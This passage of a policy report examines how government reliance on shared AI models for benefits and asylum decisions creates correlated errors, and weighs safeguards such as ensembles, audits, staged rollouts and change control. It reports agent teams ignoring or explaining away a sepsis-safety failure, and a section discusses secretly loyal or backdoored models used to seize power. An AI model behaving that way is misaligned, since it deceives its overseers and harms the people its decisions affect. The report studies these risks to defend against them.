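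This calculation overstates the protection that human officials provide, because they don't decide independently. They share managers, and they notice what happens to colleagues who object. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt's income averaging before the first letters went out, but the scheme still ran for years. The acting head of the humanities agency argued for sparing some grants and failed. Such objections seem to delay a determined government and produce witnesses more often than they stop it. The delay still gives courts and voters time to act, and the witnesses help them establish what happened.

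A model might also be better than officials at refusing unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. Unlike an official, a model has no job to lose, and every copy could refuse the same order. But someone has to decide what counts as unlawful. If the vendor decides in training, it gains some of the power that worried Hegseth. If the government decides, the safeguard is weakest when the government itself breaks the law.

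Anthropic's two restrictions show how hard this line is to draw. The company wanted both to apply even to lawful uses. Its argument about autonomous weapons was partly that its product wasn't reliable enough, which a manufacturer can reasonably say. Its argument about surveillance was closer to a judgment about what the law should be, which Congress normally decides. Someone who thinks the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier over either restriction can still agree with Lin that it wasn't entitled to punish the company.

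The democratic argument depends heavily on how quickly courts and elections can correct a government that abuses a responsive model. The grants case took 13 months, and even then the court didn't order immediate payment. Elections are years apart. The argument is therefore strongest for changes that the public can see and a later government can reverse, and weakest for instructions that nobody outside the government knows about.

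### Loyalties that nobody can see

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a more extreme form of control. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the state, so anyone who tries to seize power has to persuade or frighten many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and civil servants, a much smaller group might be able to seize power.

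Davidson and colleagues distinguish systems that are openly loyal to one leader from systems with secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model appears to serve its users normally but advances the interests of a particular person or group when it can. The researchers suggest that someone senior at an AI company could build in such a loyalty, and that models that help train their successors could pass it on, until secretly loyal systems were working in institutions such as the military.

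A secretly loyal model in a tax office might assess nearly every return fairly for years, then recommend slightly more audits of people who donate to one party. Each audit would have a plausible reason. If several agencies used the same model, the same people might also face delays with permits and visas, and no single agency would see the pattern.

This is so far hypothetical, with no known case in any government. Researchers have planted simple triggers in fairly small models, which is much easier than giving a model a lasting aim that it pursues only when doing so is useful and safe. But more capable models might be better at recognising those moments, and the methods for finding planted behaviour are already unreliable for simple triggers.

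Michael's assessment warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" from the vendor, but the customer could also be the source. A government can ask for a custom version of a model, and if the system is secret, the government's staff and contractors may be the only people outside the vendor who can test it. Their tests offer some protection against a disloyal vendor. They offer much less if the model is secretly loyal to the leaders who commission it, since those leaders can also choose the testers.

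## Whether review and appeal catch a shared error

After a model wrongly refuses a claim, several checks may still correct the error. An official signs the decision, a quality team checks a sample, the claimant can appeal, auditors study decisions in bulk, and a court may eventually hear a case. Suppose three checks each look at every decision and catch half the errors. If they miss errors independently, one error in eight gets through, but if they all miss the same errors, half get through and the second and third checks add nothing. Checks that use the same model, or that start from the same AI-written summary, are likely to miss the same errors.

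### The official who signs

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of whether people catch a model's mistakes in benefits work. In the study, 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. A control group answered unaided and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

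The chatbot's suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers got 76% of questions right with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 38% without a suggestion to 18.5% with a wrong one. There were only four easy questions, but accuracy on those fell from 75% to 30%, so many people gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right. The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, as the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

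These caseworkers help people apply for benefits and don't decide claims, and the questions were deliberately hard. But if a model wrongly refused about 6,100 claims and officials corrected 18.5% of those refusals, about 5,000 people would still go without a benefit they were owed.

How often people accept bad advice depends on who they are and how much effort it takes to correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the predicted rate of following a wrong AI recommendation was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra work or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

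Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. That fits the Colorado trial, where adjudicators usually edited the model's drafts. It fits Gosciak and colleagues' result less well, since their caseworkers averaged four years' experience, although only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material.

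Experts also need time. If ten officials share 400 claims a day, they have about 12 minutes for each. Five officials would have six minutes, which is not enough to read a 200-page medical file. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left too few resources. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous monitoring of the network.

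Those conditions limit the damage an agent could do to a computer system, but they wouldn't reveal that the agent had misread a seizure diary. Rojas works in IT, and Will doesn't report that the department has removed people from benefit decisions. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event and argued for keeping humans in the loop.

### Officials who read only the summary

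Everyone in the food-stamp experiment could read the whole question, but an official who reads a model's summary instead of the file has less information. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, now works this way in asylum cases. One of its tools summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and another searches and summarises policy on applicants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), and the interview summaries came into full use in April 2026.

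Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the summary tool is only an aid and that caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim. Caseworkers do make the decisions, but Alsherif and Deen point out that they don't have to check the summary against the transcript. A caseworker who reads only the summary won't see any facts it omits, however carefully she reads it.

In the pilot, specialists guarded against this by reading every summary first and removing the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's answer to Parliament. Even so, 23% of users weren't fully confident in the remaining summaries. After the rollout, experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found errors more often than in the pilot, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using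 AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed.

The applicant is the person most likely to spot a mistake in the summary but, as Illingworth notes, never sees it. Applicants can correct the interview record. Open Rights Group campaigns against these tools, and the 203 summaries may not be typical. A flawed summary also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

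### The quality team

Magesh and colleagues describe how state and federal teams review a random sample of American unemployment insurance decisions every quarter. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 5,000 of them, all because its model averages good and bad weeks. A sample of 500 decisions would contain about 25 of these refusals. Reviewers who read the full files would have a good chance of noticing that these claims were refused for the same reason, but if they ran the files through another copy of the model instead, they would probably find nothing wrong.

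Review works better when the model checks decisions that people made. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a model looks for errors in food-stamp cases after a caseworker's preliminary decision, and human reviewers then examine the problems it flags. The model's check serves as a second opinion because the caseworker made the first decision.

In the simulation, reviewers correct each real error they examine with 80% probability, independently of the others. Given 100 errors of one kind, they would correct between 72 and 88 nearly every time. Independence is a reasonable assumption for typing mistakes, but if the reviewers all misunderstand the same rule, they might correct none of the 100. The simulated reviewers also start with the categories that cost the most in past years. A model's new kind of mistake could easily fall into a category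 that human caseworkers rarely got wrong, and the reviewers would reach it last.

### Why agreement among copies is not confirmation

People usually treat a second reviewer's agreement as evidence that a decision is right. How strong that evidence is depends on the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. If each is wrong with probability *p* on a yes-or-no decision, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that a decision is wrong even though they agree is

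$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)}{1-2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}$$

If two reviewers each make errors 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a decision they agree on has a 0.3% chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 2.8%. If the second reviewer is a copy that always gives the same answer as the first, the chance is still 5%.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) describes how a shared error looks to a manager. Several AI agents examine a case, all reach the same conclusion with high confidence, and report no problems, just as they would if the system were working perfectly. The institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning. That seems right, but a manager needs a way to identify ambiguous cases without relying on the agents,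 such as checking whether experienced officials disagree about them.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the institute, distinguishes two reasons why agents agree on a wrong answer. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, even if they never communicate. In "conformity bias", one agent makes a mistake and the others go along with it. An agency can reduce conformity bias by hiding the first agent's assessment from the second, but this does not correct a flaw that both agents already have.

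Asking one model the same question many times has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions. On the science test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 usually gave the same answer to a question at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models do much better on such questions. The exact figure is also uncertain, because 53 people ran the tests separately and didn't log which version of the model they used.

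Reasoning may make a model's remaining errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models that can answer with or without working through a problem first, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was switched on, typically by about 13 percentage points. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but an agency that reran doubtful claims to look for disagreement would get less warning of the mistakes that remained.

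### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

An agency might use separate agents to summarise each claim file, apply the rules, write the letter and review the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can neglect problems that the same model would deal with if it worked alone.

In one experiment, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents, all copies of the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software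 caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data or to notice that it would miss sick patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and trying to fix the problem statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behaviour diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. They saw it again in a second experiment, on software that recommends news articles, but it explained that gap less well. Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap in the second experiment, so a model's performance in one kind of team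 poorly predicts its performance in another.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did adding a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Together, these changes brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the single agent's level or above.

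All the models were Claude models, and the researchers deliberately set safety against cost. A Claude model also classified the agents' behaviour, so it may share some of their blind spots, though the sepsis scores came from labelled patient records. For a benefits office, the finding suggests that a reviewing agent might check that the letter matches the assessment but not whether the man can safely be left alone after his seizures, even if the underlying model understood his condition.

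### One hundred and fifty appeals

If 3% of the 5,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, the appeals office gets 150 cases. Even if all 150 win, the other 4,850 people remain wrongly refused unless somebody uses the appeals to find them. The 3% is only an illustration, and about 65% of refused claimants in the American disability system appeal at least once. At that rate, the office would get 3,250 cases.

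Scattered errors would produce 150 grievances with different causes, such as a lost payslip, a misread date or an unopened doctor's letter. If the model's averaging caused all 150, every file would contain the same mistake, and someone who read 20 of them together would probably spot it.

But an appeals office may never put those files together. If it divides them among 30 hearing officers, each gets five a year, mixed in with other appeals, and may take the mistake for one official's lapse. The agency might also concede strong appeals before a hearing to save money, which helps those claimants but leaves no written ruling that others can use. An agency can also keep losing appeals without changing its method, as happened with Robodebt.

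Software can help collect similar cases. The US Social Security Administration already uses AI to batch similar disability claims for review, according to Magesh and colleagues. But a system that grouped claims by diagnosis would put epilepsy, multiple sclerosis and bipolar disorder in separate batches, and could hide that all three groups had lost for the same reason. Charities and lawyers who represent many people with one condition might notice the shared error sooner. An error triggered by particular wording would be harder to find this way, because the people it affects have no reason to know one another.

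A hearing officer who relies on the same model will probably see the same wrong recommendation. The model's summary may also omit the seizure diary again, but the claimant can bring the diary to the hearing and explain it, which is an advantage over a review done only on paper. Appeals will rarely reveal that a model wrongly approves claims, because people seldom complain about receiving money they aren't owed.

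### Auditing the model directly

Hedden and Raghavan's point that discrimination may be easier to find in a single algorithm seems especially strong when the alternative is a large human workforce. An auditor could take a real file in which a man's bad days come in clusters, make a second version with the same number of bad days spread evenly, and run both through the algorithm a hundred times. Nobody could do that with hundreds of officials. The auditor doesn't need to know the right decision, only whether the two versions deserve the same one.

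The auditor needs to know what to vary, and needs the same model version, prompt and reference documents that the agency used. According to Alsherif and Deen, outsiders can't repeat the process exactly in the British asylum case because the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt. Officials' edits and overrides also affect the final decisions, so testing the model alone only partly explains them. If the auditor asks another copy of the model which decisions were wrong, the audit has the same blind spot as the original assessment.

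### What a court can see

A court can rule on the method used in thousands of cases, which an ordinary appeal usually can't do. American law gives courts some grounds for such a ruling. *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by the lawyers Ascher and Lewis, argues that an agency acts arbitrarily if it rubber-stamps the output of an error-prone tool without explaining why it considers that output reliable. The paper also cites a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach an official's duty to consider the evidence.

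The analysis is provisional and concerns how agencies write regulations, not how they decide individual claims. The principle about summaries could help a claimant whose summary omitted his diary, but he would need to obtain both the summary and the file to show the omission. If the judge also relied on the model's summary, she might not realise anything was missing.

Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* describes a legal opinion that Britain's failure to tell asylum applicants about the AI tools is probably unlawful because it is procedurally unfair. The opinion does not bind any court. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the official inspector of borders and immigration has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. For now, an applicant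 who doesn't know that a model summarised her interview has little reason to ask her lawyer to look for the summary.

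## Ways to limit shared failure and capture

Reviews and appeals correct decisions after a model has made them. A government can also reduce shared errors, or limit how far they spread, by changing which models it uses, how it updates them and who may alter their instructions. Most of these safeguards are ordinary practice in software or finance, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work for language models in government.

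### Several models instead of one

A government can give different agencies different models, or have several models assess every claim and combine their answers in an ensemble. Both arrangements mainly protect against shared flaws. They also help when a supplier fails, if the models run in separate data centres.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated both arrangements for hiring. Each of 1,000 candidates had a true value, but firms saw only an estimate, the true value plus a random error. Firms made the worst choices when they all shared one estimate. Firms with separate estimates did better, and firms that all used the average of those estimates did slightly better still, because each decision then drew on every firm's information.

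The simulation assumes that the errors in separate estimates are independent. Averaging three independent models reduces the typical error by 42%. In Spiro's forecasting test, three vendors' models had an average correlation of 0.77, and at that level averaging reduces the error by only 8%.

An ensemble of three models costs roughly three times as much to run as one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical in hiring, because each firm's algorithm may rely on different information that is expensive to collect. A benefits agency could easily give the same file to three models, but all three would lack any information missing from the file.

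*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves a limit on how much independence an agency can get by training several models on its own past decisions. Training involves some random choices, so retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets a different set of cases right. But if the data contain nobody from a rare group, every model may reject that group's members, however many models the agency trains. For a condition that affects one claim in 1,000, the chance that the data contain no examples is 37% with 1,000 past decisions and 1% with 4,600. The proof concerns models that learn only from the agency's data. A language model may already have learned something about a rare condition, such as clustered seizures, from its general training.

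One person or office can also still control an ensemble by setting the rule for combining the answers or writing the prompt that all the models receive. Suppose three models each refuse 40% of claims, independently of one another. If the number of votes needed to refuse a claim drops from two to one, the ensemble's refusal rate rises from 35% to 78%. Real models agree more often than independent ones would, so the rise would be smaller, but editing a single line could still cause it. Using separate models in separate agencies is a better defence against capture, provided that each agency writes its own prompt.

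The blog post *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) compares buying from several AI vendors to a US military policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic part. The post gives no reference for the policy. The comparison works only partly, because a second plant can make the same part, but a second vendor's model will decide some claims differently. The post also points out that most advanced models run on Nvidia's chips, so a fault in those chips could affect several vendors at once.

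### Assigning claims to models at random

An agency with several models could assign each claim to one of them at random. Suppose one of its four models wrongly refuses claimants with clustered seizures because it averages their good and bad weeks. With random assignment, the agency would wrongly refuse a quarter of these claimants. If it used only the flawed model, it would refuse all of them, and if it used only one of the others, it would refuse none. Random assignment therefore leads to the same expected number of wrong refusals as choosing one of the four models blindly, but it rules out the worst case.

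Assigning claims to models at random also makes flaws easier to find. Each model gets about the same mix of claims, so the agency can compare the models' approval rates, as researchers do with judges. The comparison can show that two models differ, but not which one is right. If one model approves 50% of claims and another approves 53%, the agency would need about 4,400 claims per model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At 400 claims a day, shared among four models, that takes 44 working days, and nobody has to look at a claim twice.

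Dividing cases among different models brings luck back into the decisions. Two men with identical seizures could get different answers because the software sent their files to different models, just as people complain that immigration rulings depend on which judge hears the case. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should get equal chances of it. That view could justify a lottery for social housing when there are fewer homes than eligible families, but not for a disability benefit, which the agency owes to everyone who qualifies.

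An agency that mainly wants to find flaws can avoid this unfairness by having all four models assess the same sample of claims, acting on only one model's answers, and investigating the disagreements. But it then loses the protection against having chosen the worst model.

### How many decisions people need to check

The most direct way to find out whether a model has got worse is to have officials decide a random sample of its cases afresh, from the full file and without seeing the model's answer. If the error rate is normally *p*₀ and the agency wants to detect a rise to *p*₁, the number of cases it needs is roughly

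$$n=\left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right]^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The agency needs about 480 cases to detect a rise in its error rate from 5% to 8%. If it has to estimate its normal error rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,060 cases in each period.

These figures assume that the officials' answers are right. If officials instead get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of the model, they would disagree with it on 14% of claims before the change and 16.4% after. The agency would then need about 1,700 cases to notice the change. If the officials share the model's misunderstanding, comparing their answers with the model's won't reveal it, however large the sample.

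An agency that checks 20 of its 400 daily claims takes 24 working days to check 480. During that time, the model gets 288 more claims wrong than it would have at its earlier error rate. If each check takes an hour, the agency needs about three full-time officials to do the checking.

Random checks are too slow to catch a flaw that affects only a rare type of claim. Suppose a new version of the model refuses every claim involving clustered seizures, which account for one claim in 1,000. The overall error rate rises from 5% to about 5.1%, and detecting that takes about 375,000 cases, or nearly four years of claims. The agency would do better to run a fixed set of test files through the model every night. If the model usually approved a file last week and usually refuses it this week, something has changed, even if nobody knows the right answer. This test can expose an altered instruction within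 a day, but only if it affects a type of claim included in the set, and it doesn't reveal a flaw that was there from the start.

### Slower updates

In a staged rollout, an agency or vendor uses a new version for a small share of cases and widens its use only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this practice for its detection rules after it released a faulty file that crashed millions of computers.

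If a new version handles 10% of claims, or 40 a day, and officials check them all, they will have checked 480 after 12 working days. If its error rate is 8% instead of the old version's 5%, it will have made about 14 extra wrong decisions by then, which the officials could correct. The total would have been 144 if every office had switched on the first day. Starting with 1% of claims would be safer for claimants, but the agency would need about six months to check as many.

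The agency can also let the new version assess claims in the background while the old one still decides them. Officials then examine only the claims on which the two versions disagree. This takes little staff time and exposes no claimant to the new version's errors, but it misses any error that both versions make. Either kind of trial can also miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a sample of ChatGPT users, who liked it, and then released it to everyone.

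Staying on a fixed model version between updates protects an agency from surprise releases, but the old version keeps its flaws and its information about the law goes out of date. The agency also needs to test a replacement before the vendor retires the old version. A fixed version doesn't protect against someone editing the agency's own prompt.

### Fallbacks when a supplier fails

A second vendor on standby is the usual defence against an outage or a dispute. Suppose two vendors are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. That rises to nearly two days a year if half of each vendor's outages come from a shared cloud provider.

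The agency also has to test the standby model with its own prompt, because models from different vendors can react to the same instruction in opposite ways. Sending the standby some real claims every week is probably the best test, though it means paying two vendors all year.

Running a model with published weights on the agency's own machines removes the risk that the vendor will withdraw it, but the agency then has to buy the hardware, employ people who can run the model and install corrections itself. It also gives more power to whoever controls those machines, so it protects against capture by a vendor but not by the government.

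Officials who can decide claims without a model don't depend on any AI supplier. If each can decide eight claims a day, an agency that receives 400 claims a day needs 50 such officials to handle them all. With only five, it could decide 800 of the 8,000 claims that arrive during a month-long outage (20 working days). That might be enough to cover the urgent claims, if the agency has a good way to identify them.

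Those five officials need regular practice. They could decide 40 randomly chosen claims every day without seeing the model's answers, while the model assesses the same claims for comparison. This would give the agency 480 checks every 12 working days at little extra cost. Some of these claimants would get a different answer than the model would have given, so luck would again play a small part in the outcome. But the officials would also be well placed to notice a strange instruction and object to it. The main obstacle is money, because governments often adopt AI to employ fewer people.

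### Who may change the instructions

The simplest form of change control is to require several people to approve any edit to a prompt, reference document or model version. The software should enforce this by not loading any configuration that lacks those approvals. A written policy isn't enough, because people can bypass it, as someone bypassed xAI's review to change Grok's prompt in May 2025.

More signatures help only if the people who sign can refuse. Three officials who report to the same minister may all approve an instruction he wants. An agency could require one signature from somebody he can't dismiss, such as an official at the national audit office. Approvals also take time, which matters when a bad instruction is already affecting claims. A reasonable compromise is to let a single official restore the previous approved version immediately, but require all the signatures for anything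 new.

A public log would show the full text of every system prompt and the dates it was in use. If each decision letter gave the prompt's version number, a lawyer could see that her client lost his benefit two days after a line about ten weeks without a seizure was added. Because a published prompt can be incomplete, as Grok's was in July 2025, someone outside the agency should check that it matches what the model receives. Publishing prompts also makes it easier for applicants to tailor their claims to them, so an agency could give sensitive instructions, such as those for detecting fraud, to an auditor and publish the rest.

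Some changes to a prompt work like new rules, so agencies could publish them in advance and accept comments, as American agencies usually must for regulations. Deciding which changes count is difficult. An agency could run the old and new prompts on 1,000 past claims and count how many outcomes differ, then run the old prompt again to see how many differ by chance. If a punctuation fix changes three outcomes, and rerunning the old prompt also changes three, the fix probably had no effect.

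The agency would need to compare outcomes for each type of claim as well as in total. A prompt line that reverses nearly every decision on clustered seizures works like a new rule, even though it affects only one claim in 1,000. Public notice would make such a change hard to hide and give people time to challenge it in court. It could also delay a good correction by months, so the agency would need an exception for emergencies, preferably one that expires. Agencies have little experience applying this kind of procedure to prompts.

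All these controls cover only the official system. DOGE's question about the humanities grants never went through a shared government platform, so approvals and logs on such a platform wouldn't have caught it.

### What finance requires of its suppliers

Banks also depend on a few technology companies, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated that dependence since January 2025. According to its text on EUR-Lex, financial firms must keep a register of all their technology contracts and, before signing one for an important service, consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. They also need tested plans for leaving suppliers of important services without disrupting their own work. Contracts for those services must require the supplier to keep working for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

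Regulators use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Under DORA, they also count indirect dependence, such as when a bank's software supplier relies on another company's cloud. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the first 19 designated suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

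Under DORA, a lead regulator can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes to how it releases updates, or to contract terms that might create a single point of failure. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the regulator can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. Rejecting a recommendation doesn't lead to these fines, but national authorities can order banks to stop using the service as a last resort.

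Inspections outside the EU require the supplier's consent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will really have over cloud companies.

Britain's regime for "critical third parties" took longer to start. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) says that a Bank of England committee warned in 2021 about growing dependence on a few cloud companies. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the first four designations, covering Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect in July 2026. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), says that regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers. This looks stronger than the power to make recommendations under DORA.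 Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) says that Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies.

DORA's first annual report found that outside suppliers cause a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). It is too early to tell whether supervision under DORA reduces those failures.

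Neither regime protects a government's own agencies. DORA covers financial firms such as banks, insurers and stock exchanges, and FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that British oversight covers only the resilience of services for financial firms. If a bank and a benefits office use the same cloud, the financial regulators examine it only to protect the bank. It is unclear whether any government applies fully equivalent oversight to its own agencies' AI suppliers. GSA's new contract clause lets the American government test models and request documents, but it applies only to individual contracts and doesn't address how many agencies depend on one model.

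A register would be the easiest part of DORA to copy. It could show how many agencies use each model, including agencies that use it through a contractor.

Supervision would be harder to copy. Bank regulators are separate from the banks, but a ministry that supervised its own AI supplier would be both customer and regulator, and it might also want the model changed for political reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use a power meant for security risks to pressure a supplier over contract terms. A body that ministers can't direct would be a safer supervisor. The financial rules also deal mainly with keeping services running and secure, so a model could satisfy them while misjudging every claim involving clustered seizures.

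The table shows how far each safeguard protects against a shared flaw, a supplier's failure and a harmful change of configuration.

| Safeguard | Shared flaw | Supplier failure | Change of configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models in different agencies | Limits its reach if the models' errors differ | Helps if hosting is separate | Helps if agencies write their own prompts |
| Ensemble | Helps if the models' errors differ | Helps if hosting is separate | No, because it has one controller |
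| Random assignment | Limits its reach and helps to reveal it | Helps if hosting is separate | Little |
| Fresh human decisions on a sample | Reveals common flaws that officials don't share | No | Reveals changes with large effects |
| Nightly test files | Little | No | Reveals changes in the cases they cover |
| Staged rollout | Catches some new flaws | Limits faulty updates | Catches some mistakes, but not edits that skip the stages |
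| Fixed model version | No, it preserves existing flaws | No | Blocks new model versions only |
| Tested second vendor | Little | Yes, if hosting is separate | Little |
| Published weights on government machines | No, but allows scans for backdoors | Yes, except for hardware faults | Blocks changes by the vendor only |
| Staff able to take over | Helps if they don't share the flaw | Yes, at least for urgent claims | Helps if they notice and can object |
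| Several approvals | Little | No | Yes, if the people who sign can refuse |
| Public log of prompts | No | No | Exposes changes if the log is complete |
| Notice before rule-like changes | Little | No | Exposes and delays them |
| Supervision like DORA's | Little | Yes, in principle | Little, and it could give a government more leverage |
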